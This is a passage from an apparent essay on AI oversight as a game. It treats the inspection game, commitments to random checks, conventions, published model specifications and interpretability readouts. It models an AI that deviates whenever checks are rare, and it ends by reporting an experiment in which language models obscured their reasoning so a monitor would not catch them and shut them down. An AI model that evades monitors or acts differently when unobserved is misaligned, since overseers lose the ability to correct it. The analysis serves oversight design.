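None of these changes is necessary in the inspection game if the overseer can credibly commit to checking slightly more than 20% of the time. At 21%, the AI complies and the overseer loses 0.21 per round, compared with a loss of 1 in equilibrium.

Once the AI complies, each check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the overseer would rather stop checking and must therefore commit to it in advance. The overseer could let a random draw decide when to check, put someone else in control of the draw, and publish a record of the checks so that skipped ones are visible.

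The less the AI believes the human's commitment, the more often the human must promise to check. If the AI thinks the promise is 80% likely to hold, and otherwise expects no checks, the promised rate must exceed 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%. If it thinks the promise is 50% likely to hold, the rate must exceed 40%. Below 20%, no promised rate is high enough. If the AI dismisses the promise and always deviates, a human who checks 21% of the time loses an average of 4.16 per round, more than four times the equilibrium loss.

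An AI that learns from experience doesn't have to believe the promise at first. Suppose it starts by estimating a 10% chance of a check, weighted as if the estimate came from ten rounds of experience, and deviates until its estimate reaches 20%. If the human checks 21% of the time, this takes about 100 rounds and the human loses 416. If they check 25% of the time, it takes about 20 rounds and they lose 80. Once the AI complies, the human loses less per round at the lower rate, but needs about 8,000 rounds to make up for the slower start. An overseer whose AI model will change within months should therefore check noticeably more often than the minimum.

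### Conventions and promises

Players can also reach an equilibrium because they have agreed on it, or because everyone knows it is the usual thing to do. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as regular solutions to recurring coordination problems. People conform because they expect others to, and they would have followed a different rule if others had. Mailath's example is traffic lights. Stopping at green and going at red would also be an equilibrium, but past experience makes the usual rule obvious.

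Ask-and-oversee and play-and-trust could each become a convention in this sense. Compliance combined with occasional checks in the inspection game could not, because the human prefers to stop checking once each side expects the other to conform.

Even without a precedent, an equilibrium may be a focal point because it is better for everyone, although Mailath notes that risk can count against it. In his example, each member of a team chooses high or low effort. High effort earns 5 if everyone else chooses it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always earns 3. High effort is therefore the better choice only for a worker who is more than 60% sure that everyone else will choose it. In the ask-and-oversee game, the AI needs to be only 20% sure that the human will oversee for asking to be the better choice, so both the payoffs and the risks favour the corrigible equilibrium. Precedent favours play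 and trust if people are used to software that doesn't ask.

A promise could overcome the precedent, but only if it conveys information, a point Robert Aumann made about agreements in 1990. Mailath illustrates this by changing the team example so that low effort earns 4 when the others work hard. Even workers who plan to choose low effort will then promise high effort, so nobody learns anything from the promise.

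The same thing can happen to an overseer's promise. In the original ask-and-oversee game, a human who plans to trust the AI loses 0.1 if it asks, so they have no reason to promise oversight falsely. But suppose each request is worth 0.2 to the human because a record of requests makes their organisation look careful. A human who plans to trust the AI now gets −0.4 if it asks and −0.5 if it doesn't. They will promise oversight whether or not they intend to provide it, even though ask and oversee is still a strict equilibrium.

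Messages about risk can sometimes be more informative. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) studies messages that don't directly affect payoffs, when players must use monotonic strategies. For an AI that rates the risk of its plans, this would mean never giving a riskier plan a lower rating than a safer one. Under a further technical condition, only one equilibrium survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies, and players who keep choosing best responses also converge to it. Reasoning and learning therefore lead to the same equilibrium here too, and communication in it is informative.

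### Published specifications

Developers already publish documents that could help set expectations. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and in its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Unlike an ordinary promise, such a document can also guide training, which gives people some reason to believe it.

In the ask-and-oversee game, people would not have to believe a published specification very strongly for it to change what they do. Suppose the specification states that the AI asks before risky actions. If training succeeds, the AI always asks, and if training fails, it asks 5% of the time. The human should oversee if they think the chance of success is above about 16%. Publication could therefore move people away from play and trust, and the AI's requests would then confirm the new expectation. If the AI rarely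 asked in practice, experience would soon undo the effect.

The document must also affect what the AI expects of people. An AI that chooses by calculating payoffs has no reason to ask if only 10% of users oversee, however clearly its specification describes asking. Most users may never read the document. A developer could make the corrigible equilibrium easier to expect by also stating what overseers will do, and by designing the product so that they do it, for example by requiring users to open a request before they can approve it.

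A specification is less useful in the inspection game. If it leads the human to believe that the AI always complies, the human stops checking, and an AI that calculates its payoffs then gains 1 by deviating. The specification can make compliance reliable only if training makes the AI comply without calculating its payoffs, or if the human keeps checking despite believing that the AI will comply.

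### Reading the AI's expectations

Brandenburger and Aumann's theorem requires the players to know each other's conjectures. An overseer who could read an AI's reasoning or internal activity might get part of this knowledge directly. Suppose a tool predicts whether the AI is about to ask and is right 90% of the time. If the human puts the chance of a request at 10% before the reading, a positive result raises that estimate to 50% and a negative one lowers it to about 1%. The human should oversee the AI if the result is positive and trust it otherwise.

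By itself, this only helps the overseer follow the AI to whichever equilibrium the AI expects. The AI also has to know how the overseer will use the tool's prediction, which the overseer can tell it by publishing a rule. If the rule is to oversee whenever the tool predicts that the AI will ask, and the AI believes the overseer will follow it, asking earns the AI −0.24 on average and playing earns −0.51, so the AI asks.

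An imperfect tool does not completely remove play and trust. A human who is certain that the AI will play dismisses every positive reading as an error, so the AI has no reason to ask. The economist Kyle Bagwell made this point in 1995 about imperfectly observed commitments in general. In this game, however, the human needs only a little doubt to respond to a positive reading. With a 90% accurate tool, they respond if they initially saw at least a 2.7% chance that the AI would ask. With a 99% accurate tool, 0.25% is enough.

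These calculations assume that the AI does not disguise its reasoning. Hudson tested language models in a setting where they could obscure their written reasoning to stop a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. The models did this far less often when the prompt described the modified goal. They were only told to pursue that goal, not trained to, so the experiment doesn't show whether training could make them keep their reasoning readable.
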